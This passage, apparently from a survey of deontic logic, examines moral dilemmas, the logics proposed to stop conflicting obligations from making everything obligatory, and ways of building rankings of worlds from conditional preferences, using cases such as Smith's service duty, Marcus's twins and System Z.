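Ranking possible drafts leads to a different answer. The best drafts have exactly one mistake, and if the claims are equally important, there is one such draft for each claim. So it is false that Laura ought to report the first claim correctly, because one of the best drafts gets it wrong. She ought to include exactly one mistake and may put it anywhere, which fits what the therapist wants. But this approach assumes that we should assess whole drafts rather than single claims. Lissia and Sprenger object that simply assuming that best choices are compatible begs the question, and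 they want a general argument that they are. In Laura's case there is at least some reason to assess whole drafts, since the harm of a mistake in the first claim depends on whether it is her only one.

### Are there real dilemmas?

If nobody ever has two duties that conflict, explosion is harmless, because its premises are never true together. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone does. Goble's example is Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon and has an important committee meeting at the same time. She ought to do each but can't do both. Her two duties don't yet form a contradiction, because the contradictory of "Ada ought to go to the circus" is "it is not the case that Ada ought to go to the circus". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out two arguments that derive contradictions from such cases using common principles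 of deontic logic.

The better-known argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do:

1. Ada ought to go to the circus, and she ought to go to the meeting.
2. She ought to do both, by aggregation.
3. So she can do both, because "ought" implies "can".
4. But she can't.

The other argument doesn't rely on either of these principles. Given the times, going to the circus means missing the meeting. If we extend inheritance to whatever an act makes unavoidable in the circumstances, Ada ought to miss the meeting. But she also ought to attend it, which violates the ban on conflicts.

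Defenders of dilemmas have mostly attacked the first argument. Bernard Williams rejected aggregation in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), as did Bas van Fraassen in 1973. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg instead rejected the principle that "ought" implies "can". Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's view that conflicts are contingent. Ada's two duties are not contradictory in themselves, and they clash only because of the timetable. But Beirlaen thinks Williams went too far in rejecting every use of aggregation, and would make its use depend on whether the agent can fulfil the combined duty. Smith's case supports this objection, because the usual argument that he ought to serve combines his two duties.

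The encyclopedia calls it odd that the debate concentrates on the first argument, when the principles in the second have a better claim to be true by virtue of what "ought" means. Even Lemmon thought that very little would be left of deontic logic without the ban on conflicts. The second argument seems harder to resist for someone who accepts inheritance. But inheritance has faced objections since Ross's letter example, and many defenders of dilemmas reject its use in this argument.

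Dilemmas also face a practical objection. A moral theory should guide people's actions, and one that requires two incompatible acts does not. In 1980, Ruth Barcan Marcus answered the related charge that a code that produces dilemmas must be inconsistent. She defined rules as consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world. The host's two rules pass this test, since on most evenings nobody both drinks and faces an emergency. According to the encyclopedia, this is little comfort to someone in a conflict. A defence lawyer has to keep a client's confidences and be candid with the court. These duties would be compatible if clients never lied under oath, but some clients do.

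Williams and Marcus both argued from the feelings that remain after a conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who wanted both to join the Free French forces in the Second World War and to stay with his mother, who depended on him. Whichever he does, he will feel guilty, and it seems right that he should. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he does wrong either way.

Opponents answer that the appropriate feeling may be regret, which people can feel without believing they have done wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain but has no reason to feel guilty about the operation. Anyone who insists that the student should feel guilt, and not just regret, is assuming that he faces a dilemma. This is a strong reply, since both sides can accept that the feelings are real and explain them.

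Cases of perfect symmetry are more difficult for opponents. Marcus imagined twins whose lives are in danger and a rescuer who can save either but not both. The same principle supports both duties, so it makes no sense to say that one principle overrides another. And if the rescuer has no final duty to save the first twin and none to save the second, then, as Goble remarks, the rescuer might as well save neither.

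The usual way to avoid this conclusion is to say that the rescuer ought to save one twin or the other. We already say that someone who can afford one large donation ought to give it to one of several good causes, and does nothing wrong by leaving out the others. A ranking gives the same result, because the two worlds where one twin survives tie at the top. Saving one or the other is therefore obligatory, but saving a particular one is not. Some philosophers find this answer less convincing when every option is forbidden, as for the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A concentration camp guard tells her to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will if she refuses.

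Some conflicts are unresolved without being ties. Thomas Nagel argued that values come from different sources, which we can't always compare, so some conflicts have no resolution. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* observes that the dispute is therefore partly about the nature of reasons, which logic cannot settle. Leaving gaps in the ranking doesn't help represent such dilemmas either, whichever way we read "best".

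### Prima facie and final duties

W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), offered a way to accept the examples without accepting dilemmas. In his example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose comes across the victims of a serious accident. The promise creates a prima facie duty, which is what a person ought to do based on one valid moral consideration alone. The victims' need creates another. The two duties conflict, but the second is weightier, so the person's duty, all things considered, is to help. Ross added that the person should make it up to the friend, which explains why an apology can be in order even though nobody did anything wrong.

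Ross's distinction works well for the guest whose friend is dying and who has had one glass of wine. But it doesn't show that one duty outweighs the other in every conflict, and in the case of the twins neither does. It doesn't solve the logical problem either. If final duties never conflict, all the principles of SDL can hold for them, but prima facie duties do conflict, and people reason with them too. Nair makes the same point about reasons, since everyone agrees that there can be a reason to do something and a reason not to. The two patterns that led to explosion are just as plausible for reasons. So even someone who thinks there are no dilemmas needs to know how to reason from conflicting considerations.

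Another suggestion is that "ought" has several meanings, so a legal duty and a religious one never really contradict each other. Goble uses Smith's case against this. Neither the law nor his religion alone requires Smith to perform public service. He ought to do it because of both together, so there must be an "ought" that draws on both sources. The suggestion also wouldn't help with the twins, whose claims on the rescuer have the same source.

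Azizah al-Hibri connected Ross's distinction with conditional obligation. On her account, a prima facie duty depends on one morally significant circumstance and a final duty depends on all of them. O(not-d/a) and O(d/h) would then be prima facie duties, and the final duty would be whatever holds given a, h and everything else that matters morally. This fits the table of penalties, where the hosts agreed about each circumstance alone but disagreed about the two together. It also means we can't work out final duties from prima facie ones without further information, such as the weight of each duty.

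Hansson argues that the antecedents can't hold all that information, because nobody could finish listing a rule's exceptions. He imagines that he has promised to meet his six-year-old nephew at the station. On the way he finds an accident victim who needs mouth-to-mouth resuscitation, which excuses him from being on time. Then he recognises the victim as someone with a deadly disease that spreads through blood. The victim is bleeding from the mouth and Hansson has a sore lip, so he may refuse to resuscitate. If he can't help in any other way, he has to meet his nephew on time after all. A rule about keeping promises that covered all this in advance would also have to cover murder and the prevention of wars.

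## Which rule should be given up so that one conflict does not make everything obligatory?

Suppose the guest really has a duty to drive her friend to hospital and, because she has been drinking, a duty not to drive. As we saw, dropping the ban on conflicts still leaves her with a duty to burn the curtains (b). Dropping the principle that "ought" implies "can" doesn't help either. We must give up some other rule, but people also use each candidate in reasoning that seems perfectly good.

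The usual test is a puzzle that Bas van Fraassen raised in 1973, crediting Stalnaker. John Horty's version of it is the case of Smith, who ought to fight in the army or do alternative service (f or s), and ought not to fight. Here is the argument that he ought to do alternative service, beside the bad one:

| Step | Smith | The guest |
|---|---|---|
| Given | O(f or s), O(not-f) | Od, O(not-d) |
| Inheritance | not needed | O(d or b) |
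| Aggregation | O((f or s) and not-f) | O((d or b) and not-d) |
| Inheritance | Os | Ob |

The last two steps are the same in both columns. The only difference is that "fight or serve" was one of Smith's original duties, while "drive or burn the curtains" was derived from the duty to drive. A logic that accepts the first argument and rejects the second must keep track of where a duty came from, which the formula O(f or s) does not show.

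In *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009), Goble measured the existing proposals against three criteria of adequacy, found them all unsatisfactory and introduced a new logic. His chapter in the handbook of Gabbay and colleagues sets out three criteria:

1. Conflicts of obligation are consistent.
2. A conflict does not make everything obligatory, or everything possible obligatory.
3. The logic explains why arguments like the one about Smith seem valid.

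The third criterion is deliberately loose. For instance, an argument that relies on an unstated premise may pass if the premise is plausible. SDL meets only this criterion.

### Giving up aggregation

Goble's logic P keeps inheritance and drops aggregation. Given a ranking of worlds, OA is true when there is an A-world such that every world at least as good as it is also an A-world. This condition doesn't refer to the best worlds.

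In the first of three worlds, the guest drives to the hospital. In the second, she stays with her friend and doesn't drive. In the third, she doesn't drive and burns the curtains. The third world is worse than either of the first two, which are not comparable with each other.

- Od is true because of the first world. No other world is at least as good, and she drives in it.
- O(not-d) is true because of the second world, for the same reason.
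- O(d and not-d) is false, because she doesn't both drive and not drive in any world.
- Ob is false. She burns the curtains only in the third world, and there are better worlds where she doesn't.

Gaps in the ranking did not help with dilemmas as long as we looked for the best worlds. But under P, she has exactly the two duties the story describes, and no duty to burn anything.

Aggregation is valid again if the ranking is transitive and compares every pair of worlds. Suppose world u makes OA true and world v makes OB true. One of them, say u, is at least as good as the other, so every world at least as good as u is also at least as good as v. A and B therefore both hold in all of these worlds, including u. Goble proved that SDL is the logic of rankings that are transitive and compare all worlds, while P is the logic of all rankings. On this semantics, someone who believes that obligations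 can conflict just has to believe that some outcomes are not comparable.

However, P fails van Fraassen's test. We can reuse the same three worlds, where Smith fights in the first, does nothing in the second and does alternative service in the third. O(f or s) is true because of the first world and O(not-f) because of the second, but Os is false. This model describes a man who has both a duty to fight and a duty not to fight, which is not Smith's problem. But "fight or serve" is obligatory for that man too, by inheritance, so P does not distinguish his case from Smith's.

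Horty argues that this matters even though Smith will do alternative service anyway if he fulfils both his duties. He thinks a logic should describe Smith's situation as well as guide his actions. Suppose that if Smith ought to do alternative service, he ought to enrol in a training programme. In P we can't infer that he ought to enrol.

The obvious repair, aggregating only those duties that a person can fulfil together, still makes everything that is possible obligatory. It keeps the argument about Smith valid, but it also allows the guest's derivation, since she can burn the curtains and not drive.

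The conditional version of P applies the same test to A-worlds only. O(B/A) is true when A and B both hold in some world and every A-world at least as good as that one is a B-world. If the two outcomes in the bottom row of the table of penalties for drinking and emergencies are left uncompared, O(not-d/a) and O(d/h) are still true, and O(d/a and h) and O(not-d/a and h) both become true. The guest's rules and her dilemma can therefore be true together in one model. The rules don't imply the dilemma, though, because they are also true on rankings that settle what she should do.

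### One ranking for each standard

Some conflicts arise between two standards rather than from gaps in one. Goble (2004), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II*, represents these with "multiplex" models, which contain several rankings. An "ought" that doesn't mention a standard then has two senses. In the indefinite sense, A ought to be the case if at least one ranking makes it obligatory, and in the core sense, only if every ranking does.

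If each ranking is transitive and compares all worlds, the core "ought" obeys SDL and the indefinite "ought" obeys P. If A is a core duty, no standard requires not-A. If "A implies B" is a core duty and some standard requires A, then some standard requires B. If the rankings leave some worlds uncompared, both senses of "ought" obey only P.

The standards can themselves be ranked, as when one body of law is superior to another. B is then at least as obligatory as A if, for every standard that requires A, a standard of at least equal authority requires B. A conditional version is also possible, but nobody had fully worked out its logic when Goble wrote.

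Multiplex models describe Smith naturally, with one ranking for the law and one for his religion, but they wrongly imply that he has no duty to perform alternative service. He can satisfy the law by fighting and his religion by doing nothing, so neither ranking makes alternative service obligatory, and it is not a duty in either the indefinite or the core sense. Smith's duty comes from combining the two rankings, each of which is coherent on its own.

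### Restricting inheritance

Goble's DPM systems, the "deontic logics of permitted distribution", restrict inheritance instead. When A logically implies B, OA yields OB only if A is also permitted. The derivation in the guest example then fails at its first step, because getting from Od to O(d or b) requires Pd, and O(not-d) means that driving is not permitted. DPM also avoids the milder kinds of explosion Goble checked for, in which a conflict implies that every act is either obligatory or forbidden.

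The argument about Smith works with the added premise that he is permitted to do alternative service and not fight. Aggregation gives O(s and not-f), and Os follows given this permission. The permission seems to be part of the story anyway.

The simplest version, DPM.1, does not restrict aggregation, so the guest has a duty to both drive and not drive. This duty is impossible to fulfil, but it does not make everything else obligatory. DPM.1 applies inheritance only to what is permitted, and a contradiction is not permitted because its negation is a logical truth, which DPM.1 counts as obligatory. Another version, DPM.2, also restricts aggregation. It combines OA and OB only if "A and B" is permitted, which preserves the principle that "ought" implies "can". In *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) prefer to require that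 A and B are each permitted, since the aim is to keep conflicting duties out of further reasoning.

These systems have a neighbourhood semantics, in which each world comes with a list of the propositions that are obligatory there. For DPM, if A is on the list and not-A isn't, then everything that A implies must be on it too. This condition only restates the restricted rule. Goble conceded in the handbook that there is little to recommend the restriction except that it works, and that he had become less optimistic about these systems.

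Strasser and colleagues object that someone has to add the permissions by hand, and must already know where the conflicts are to know which permissions are safe. Suppose the guest ought to take Ann home, ought to take Ben home, and ought to take Carla or David home. She also ought not to take both Ann and Carla, and ought not to take both Ben and David. Although no two of these duties conflict, in DPM.1 they become inconsistent once we add that she may take Ann, that she may take Ben, and that she may take Carla or David, and every statement then follows.

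The conditional versions of DPM have a similar problem, which Straßer (2010), in *An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas*, illustrates with table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but you ought to if you are served asparagus. Goble's preferred system uses a weakened form of rational monotony to apply general duties to particular situations. If we add that it is permitted to be served asparagus and not eat with your fingers, the system implies that you ought not to eat asparagus with your fingers. It therefore turns an exception into a conflict. If etiquette merely permits you to eat asparagus with your fingers, the system implies a contradiction.

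Another case in the handbook is harder for DPM because no added permission helps. Roberts ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service. He also ought not to pay those taxes but to volunteer to help the homeless. The two demands conflict over the taxes, but it seems fair to infer that he ought to register and that he ought to volunteer. In DPM we can infer at most one of these:

1. Let A and B be two duties that Roberts can't fulfil together, so that A implies not-B.
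2. Suppose that A is permitted. Then OA yields O(not-B).
3. B is therefore not permitted, and inheritance does not apply to it.

### Restricting which sentences count as equivalent

Goble also tried restricting the standard rule that logically equivalent sentences are interchangeable after O. His basic deontic logic, BDL, allows this only for simple equivalences, such as that between "A and B" and "B and A". BDL can then include the pattern of the argument about Smith as a basic rule, alongside full aggregation and the inference from O(A and B) to OA. It drops the step from OA to O(A or B). Every sentence letter in a derived obligation must occur in one of the original obligations, so a conflict about driving cannot lead to an obligation about curtains.

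BDL meets all three of Goble's criteria and blocks the inference from an obligation to post a letter to an obligation to post or burn it. But it cannot allow A to be replaced with the logically equivalent "A and (A or B)", because that would bring back explosion. At the time of the handbook the system had no semantics, so the only reason to accept some equivalences and reject others was that the rejected ones led to unwanted results. Until someone provides a semantics, BDL seems to list the inferences we want more than it explains why they hold.

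### Changing the logic of "not"

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. A deontic logic of this kind can keep aggregation and inheritance in full and still avoid explosion. The guest's last step uses disjunctive syllogism to go from "(d or b) and not-d" to b. This rule fails in a system like Graham Priest's logic LP, where a sentence can be both true and false. If d is both and b is simply false, then "d or b" and "not-d" are true but b is not. If this holds in every permissible world, Od and O(not-d) are true and Ob is not.

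But the argument about Smith uses the same rule, so it fails too. Defenders of paraconsistent logic have two replies. One is that "or" has a second meaning, on which "he fights or serves" amounts to "if he doesn't fight, he serves". If Smith's first duty has this meaning, Os follows. The other is that we tacitly assume that "Smith fights" is not both true and false in any permissible world.

Goble raises a difficulty for the second reply. Anyone who can say that a sentence is not both true and false can also define a stronger "not", meaning that a sentence is false and in no way true. If the guest ought to drive and ought not to drive in this stronger sense, everything is obligatory again. Defenders of the reply would have to show that such conflicts never arise, but the usual examples of dilemmas seem to support the existence of these conflicts just as well.

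One could treat conflicting preferences in the same way. Suppose the guest wants to stay and also wants not to stay. If wanting not to stay implies that she doesn't want to stay, we can argue like this:

1. She wants to stay.
2. So she wants to stay or she wants to burn the curtains.
3. She wants not to stay, so she doesn't want to stay.
4. So she wants to burn the curtains.

Without disjunctive syllogism, line 4 no longer follows. The rule could still be reliable in most cases, because it fails only when preferences conflict, and most don't. A simpler response is that her preferences depend on context. She wants to stay when she hears the music and wants to leave when she thinks about the morning, so there is no contradiction. This probably explains many cases, though people sometimes want both at once. Even then, we may not need a new logic. Line 3 assumes that nobody wants something and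 its opposite, which is the ban on conflicts applied to wants. Anyone who believes that preferences conflict already has a reason to reject that assumption, and without it the argument fails even in ordinary logic.

### Fixing the order of the steps

In the table at the start, the good argument uses aggregation first and inheritance second. The bad one has to use inheritance before aggregation, to introduce the curtains. Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, base their system on this difference, with two obligation operators, O1 and O2. We can aggregate O1 duties if it is possible to fulfil them together, but inheritance doesn't apply to them. Inheritance applies to O2 duties, but aggregation doesn't. O1A yields O2A, but not the reverse.

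We start with O1 duties and derive O2 duties from them. Smith's two duties combine into O1(s and not-f), which yields O2(s and not-f) and then O2(s). The guest's derivation fails because O1(d) doesn't yield O1(d or b). It does yield O2(d or b), but this can't be combined with O2(not-d) to derive O2(b).

Both operators can be defined on the same ranking of worlds. O2 has the same truth condition as P. O1A is true when A is possible and every world at least as good as some A-world is also an A-world. Suppose now that the third of the three worlds is worse than the second but not comparable with the first. O1(d) and O1(not-d) are then both true, because no world where the guest drives is comparable with one where she doesn't. But O1(d or b) is false, because she burns the curtains in the third world but neither drives nor burns them in the second, which is better. For the same reason, O1(f or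 s) is false for the man torn between fighting and not fighting. The ranking therefore distinguishes him from Smith, which P could not do.

Van der Torre and Tan use the same device for the gentle murderer, who ought not to kill (k) but ought to kill gently (g) if he kills:

1. O(not-k).
2. O(not-g), by inheritance, because killing gently is killing.
3. O(not-g/k), by strengthening the antecedent.
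4. This contradicts O(g/k), the rule that he ought to kill gently if he kills.

In the two-phase system, strengthening belongs to the first phase and inheritance to the second, so line 3 no longer follows. We can't strengthen line 1 directly either, because strengthening requires that the duty and the new condition can hold together. Chisholm's case has a similar solution.

Goble doubts that the two operators correspond to anything in English. Nobody hearing about Smith would think that "ought" changes its meaning between the premises and the conclusion, but the argument is not valid with either operator alone. The order of the steps also excludes some harmless reasoning. From O(not-f) we could infer O(not-f or s), combine this with O(f or s), and conclude Os. This reaches the same correct conclusion, but the system excludes it because it uses inheritance before combining the obligations.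 Of Nair's four assumptions about what leads to explosion, the two-phase system gives up the one that lets derived conclusions serve as premises for further derivations.

This causes trouble when we have to split a duty into parts before using it. Suppose Thomas has one duty to pay federal taxes and either fight or do alternative service, and another neither to pay those taxes nor to fight. His duties conflict over taxes, as Roberts's do, and it seems to follow, as it did for Smith, that he ought to do alternative service. But his two duties can't be aggregated as they stand, and aggregation is no longer allowed once we have separated out the parts about fighting and service.

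### Keeping each rule until it causes trouble

Adaptive logics give up another of Nair's assumptions, that new premises never remove a conclusion. In these logics, we interpret a set of duties as containing as few conflicts as possible and apply the rules of SDL wherever no conflict prevents it. Diderik Batens has done the most to develop adaptive logics as a general method.

The system of Strasser and colleagues builds on DPM. In DPM, when A implies B, OA always yields "OB, or else OA and O(not-A)". An adaptive proof goes ahead and concludes OB, with a note that this assumes there is no conflict about A. If the conflict turns up later, the conclusion is struck out. Suppose that the guest has her two duties about driving and also ought to thank her host and lock the door:

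1. Od.
2. O(not-d).
3. O(she thanks her host and locks the door).
4. O(she thanks her host), from line 3, assuming no conflict about line 3.
5. O(d or b), from line 1, assuming no conflict about driving.

Lines 1 and 2 contradict the assumption behind line 5, so we strike out line 5. Line 4 stands, and nobody had to add a permission by hand. Strasser and colleagues proved that their systems yield exactly the same conclusions as SDL from any set of premises that is consistent in SDL.

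Smith therefore ought to do alternative service, but this conclusion is provisional. If we learn that he also ought not to do it, the adaptive proof withdraws the conclusion, while the two-phase system would keep it.

Sometimes we can tell that at least one duty is in conflict, but not which. Straßer imagines that Anne and Bob are drowning and you ought to save each of them, but only one can be saved. A cautious strategy would distrust both duties, so you would have no duty to save Anne or Bob. Straßer instead assumes that there are as few conflicts as possible. Then either the duty to save Anne is sound or the duty to save Bob is, and either one implies that you ought to save Anne or Bob. This strategy gives a better answer but makes the logic computationally more complex.

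The method can block inferences even from duties that conflict with nothing. Strasser and colleagues give a counterexample to their own systems. Suppose the guest ought to take Ann home, ought to take Ben home, and ought not to take both. She also has a single duty to leave by ten and not to take both, and another single duty to thank her host and lock the door. Nothing conflicts with the duty to thank her host and lock the door, but in their systems it no longer follows that she ought to thank her host. They leave fixing this to future work.

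Goble built another adaptive logic on P, in which inheritance holds without restriction and we apply aggregation provisionally. This system handles the cases of Roberts and Thomas as well as that of Smith, because we can first split their duties into parts and then aggregate the parts that are free of conflict.

### Roberts, Thomas and a train ticket

All the systems in the following table meet Goble's first two criteria, except that a paraconsistent logic fails the second if it includes the stronger "not". They differ on the third, and whether a system meets it depends on how many arguments we expect it to explain.

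| System | What it restricts or gives up | Smith | Roberts | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | aggregation | no | yes | no |
| DPM | inheritance | with an added permission | no | no |
| BDL | replacing equivalent sentences | yes | yes | yes |
| Paraconsistent | disjunctive syllogism | only if reinterpreted | yes | no |
| Two-phase | reusing conclusions | with two kinds of "ought" | yes | no |
| Adaptive, based on DPM | keeping conclusions when premises are added | yes | no | no |
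| Adaptive, based on P | keeping conclusions when premises are added | yes | yes | yes |

By this count, BDL and the adaptive logic based on P do best, and only the second has a semantics. But it isn't obvious that a good logic should allow the Roberts inference. Strasser and colleagues describe someone who ought to take the train to London and buy a ticket for it, and who also ought not to take the train. We shouldn't conclude that this person ought to buy the ticket, since it is useless without the journey. Their adaptive systems don't allow this conclusion, but BDL and the adaptive logic based on P do, because both let us infer OB from O(A and B) even when there is a conflict about A.

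The inference about the ticket has the same form as the one that Roberts ought to register for national service. In both, one half of a joint duty is supposed to remain binding despite a conflict about the other half. A logic based only on the form of "ought" sentences must therefore treat the two alike. They differ because the law could have required Roberts to register whether or not he paid his taxes, whereas the only reason to buy the ticket was to take the train. Van Fraassen had already wondered in 1973 whether a logic of "ought" sentences could be enough, or whether we also need to talk about the commands behind them.

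## Can many conditional preferences be merged into one ranking?

So far we have taken the ranking of worlds for granted, but hardly anyone states one. A host who asks guests not to drive after drinking, and to drive if someone needs hospital, has stated two rules without comparing the eight possible combinations of drinking, driving and needing hospital. If obligations depend on a ranking, there must be a way to derive it from the rules. Gillies (2021), in *A problem about preference*, argues that there may be no good way to do this.

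Gillies starts from local preferences. Someone with a local preference for B given A prefers B to not-B when A holds, and need not have any view about other cases. If you promise an editor that you will review a paper, you have a local preference for reviewing it given that you promised. This preference doesn't determine how good it would be to review the paper if you hadn't promised.

A world violates this preference if A is true and B is false in it, and satisfies the preference otherwise. So a world where you made no promise satisfies it, just as a material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false.

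### Ranking worlds by compliance

In the standard construction, one world is at least as good as another if it complies with every local preference that the other complies with. Two worlds are not comparable if each complies with a preference that the other violates. The linguist Angelika Kratzer ranks worlds this way in her influential account of words like "must" and "ought". She calls the set of propositions used to rank worlds an ordering source. Here it contains one material conditional, "A implies B", for each local preference. Prakken and Sergot's ranking by violations started from the same comparison.

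Gillies combines this ranking with the known facts. B ought to be the case if it holds in every unbeaten world compatible with those facts.

Suppose your only local preference is for going to the pub given that you promised to go. If you know nothing relevant, the unbeaten worlds include some where you promised and you go, and others where you didn't promise and you stay at home, so you have no duty either way. Once you know that you promised, the best remaining worlds are those where you go, so you ought to go.

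The construction also works for the designated driver. Once she drinks, she has broken the rule that she should stay sober in every remaining world, so that rule no longer ranks any of them above the others. If she drives, she also breaks the alcohol rule, so she ought to take a taxi.

Kratzer's example of the mayor involves a conflict. You would rather become mayor than not, and you would rather stay out of the pub than go. Unfortunately, nobody becomes mayor without going to the pub. This rules out the one kind of world that complies with both preferences and leaves three:

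- You go to the pub and become mayor, which flouts the second preference.
- You stay away and don't become mayor, which flouts the first.
- You go to the pub and still don't become mayor, which flouts both.

Nothing ranks above either of the first two, and they can't be compared with each other. You therefore have no duty to go and no duty to stay away, but you have a disjunctive duty to become mayor or stay out of the pub.

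The guest is in a similar position if she has been drinking and her friend needs to go to hospital. Driving breaks one of the host's rules and not driving breaks the other, so she may do either. This seems fair, since the host never said which rule matters more. Someone who thinks she faces a real dilemma can keep the same ranking and use the truth condition of Goble's logic P, under which both duties hold.

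The ranking does reproduce the odd result about the office with two rules on ties. Whenever a Friday falls on the first of the month, one of the rules is broken, so the ranking implies that if it is Friday, it ought not to be the first.

Exceptions cause a more serious problem. Suppose you prefer going to the pub to not going, but on Sundays you prefer not to go. If today is Sunday, it seems clear that you ought to stay away. But going satisfies the general preference and violates the one about Sundays, while staying away does the reverse. The construction therefore makes the two options incomparable, wrongly treating this as a stalemate like the mayor's. The designated driver's broken rule stopped mattering because she could no longer comply with it, but you can still comply with your general preference by going to the pub, so it continues to count.

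An obvious repair is to ignore a preference when a more specific one applies. Gillies objects that we would then be weighing the preferences ourselves, which the construction was supposed to do for us. Which preference is more specific can also depend on the facts. Suppose you prefer going to the pub if Alex goes, and prefer not going if Chris goes. Chris never goes without Alex, and tonight Chris is going. Gillies thinks you ought to stay away. The preference about Chris is more specific because Chris's presence guarantees Alex's, but we can't tell this from the two preferences alone.

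### Using every ranking that fits

Gillies calls a ranking faithful to a local preference for B given A if the best A-world on it is a B-world, that is, if the ranking makes O(B/A) true. The compliance ranking fails this test on Sundays, because you are in the pub in one of the unbeaten Sunday worlds. A preference used to construct the ranking is therefore not true on it.

Gillies next considers all the rankings without ties or gaps that are faithful to every local preference. On this proposal, B ought to be the case if it holds in the best remaining world on each of these rankings. Philosophers sometimes represent imprecise degrees of belief similarly, with a set of probability functions instead of just one.

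This gives the right answer about Sundays, since the best Sunday world on any faithful ranking is one where you stay away. If you prefer B given A and also prefer not-B given A, no ranking is faithful to both, so your preferences are inconsistent. The same conflict results in a stalemate under the compliance ranking. Gillies considers the change an improvement, though a defender of dilemmas would not.

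The proposal lets irrelevant facts, such as rain, remove obligations. None of your preferences concerns rain, so you should still stay away from the pub on a wet Sunday. But some faithful rankings put going to the pub above staying away on wet Sundays, as long as the very best Sunday is a dry one without the pub. These rankings are enough to remove the duty, and almost any other irrelevant fact would do the same, so Gillies concludes that almost nothing would be obligatory. The guest example required a logic without unrestricted strengthening of the antecedent so that an emergency could change what the guest should do, but under this proposal almost any fact can change what someone should do.

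The disjunctive duty in the mayor's case disappears too. A faithful ranking only has to have becoming mayor without going to the pub as its top result, so the worst result, going to the pub and not becoming mayor, can come second.

### Assuming that every world is as good as it can be

In *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, Boutilier encountered the problem of irrelevant facts while working on planning systems. His conditional preference I(B|A), "if A then ideally B", has the same truth condition as O(B/A), on rankings that compare all worlds. In his version of Chisholm's case, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. She ought to call if she buys it, and ought not to call if she doesn't. She doesn't buy it, so she ought not to call. That conclusion no longer follows if we add that it will rain, because the premises don't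 exclude a ranking on which rain changes whether she ought to call.

Boutilier's solution comes from default reasoning, where a rule about birds should still apply to a bird that happens to be wet. Judea Pearl's System Z selects the ranking that places each world as high as the preferences allow:

1. The first group contains each preference for B given A such that some world makes both A and B true and complies with all the preferences.
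2. Set this group aside and repeat the test with the preferences that are left. Those that pass form the second group, and so on.
3. A world that flouts nothing has rank 0, which is the best. Any other world has the number of the highest group in which it flouts a preference.

In the Sunday case, the general preference for the pub is in the first group, because you can satisfy every preference by going on a weekday. The preference about Sundays is in the second group, because you can't stay away on a Sunday without violating the general preference. Going on a weekday therefore has rank 0, staying away on any day has rank 1, and going on a Sunday has rank 2, so you ought to stay away on Sundays whether it is wet or dry.

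For the designated driver, System Z produces exactly the three-level ranking that we assumed earlier.

Gillies tests this construction with the example of a runner. It is better to wear sunglasses on a run and better to run early, except that in January it is better to run later. On a January run, you should presumably still wear sunglasses. But a late run already violates the preference for running early, which puts it at rank 1. Leaving the sunglasses at home violates another preference in the same group, so a late run without them is also at rank 1, and the duty to wear them is lost.

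Boutilier had pointed out that this happens because System Z ignores how many preferences of the same priority a world violates. He refers to a refinement that counts them, which would restore the sunglasses preference. It doesn't help with Alex and Chris, because each option there violates one preference from the first group.

We could try to fix that case by removing the worlds where Chris goes without Alex before we form the groups. The preference about Chris would then move to the second group, as it should. But if we likewise remove the worlds where you become mayor without going to the pub, no remaining world complies with both preferences in the mayor's case, so the first group is empty and System Z produces no ranking.

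The table shows which of the expected duties each construction yields:

| Case | Expected duty | Compliance | All faithful rankings | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | go to the pub | yes | yes | yes |
| Mayor | become mayor or stay out of the pub | yes | no | no |
| Sunday | stay away | no | yes | yes |
| Wet Sunday | stay away | no | no | yes |
| January run | wear sunglasses | yes | no | no |
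| Alex and Chris | stay away | no | no | no |

Gillies also objects to the optimism of System Z. He proves that moving any single world up its ranking, while leaving the others in place, would conflict with some preference. People who haven't said how bad an outcome is may not have thought about it, so ranking it as high as possible may be less sensible than assuming that things are normal until we learn otherwise. In Boutilier's example, not calling ranks the same whether or not one buys a ticket, only because nobody said how bad it is to arrive unannounced.

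When the guest's two rules conflict, System Z ranks driving and not driving equally, so she may do either. Boutilier mentions that a version with gaps in the ranking can make both I(B|A) and I(not-B|A) true.

Gillies doesn't offer a construction of his own. He concludes that we must either give up the direct link between obligation and preference or rethink what preferences are. In the abstract of a talk on the same problem, he connected it with a version of Arrow's theorem, the result that no way of merging several people's rankings into one can satisfy a few reasonable-looking conditions all at once.

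### All else being equal

The strange conclusion about Fridays arose because the ranking compared Fridays on different dates. Von Wright had proposed a narrower comparison in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). On his approach, a preference for B given A means that if two A-worlds differ only in whether B is true, the B-world is better. The rule about ties then compares a Friday with a tie to the same Friday without one, so it implies nothing about which date is best.

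Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, represent such preferences as a network, with a table for each variable and arrows from the variables it depends on. For the designated driver we need two variables and one arrow, from drinking to driving:

- **Drinking** depends on nothing. Staying sober is better.
- **Driving** depends on drinking. If she is sober, driving is better. If she has been drinking, not driving is better.

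A worsening flip changes one variable to its less preferred value and leaves the rest alone. Starting with the world where she is sober and drives, we can make three such flips:

1. She doesn't drive. She is now sober, and her friends have no lift.
2. She drinks. She has now had wine and doesn't drive.
3. She drives. She is now drunk at the wheel.

Each world is worse than the one before, so this small network ranks all four. To find what she ought to do after drinking, we hold drinking fixed and look up the better value for driving, which is not to drive. The network also ranks staying sober and not driving above drinking and taking a taxi, while System Z ranked the two equally. They differ here because the duty to stay sober now applies all else being equal, including when she isn't going to drive.

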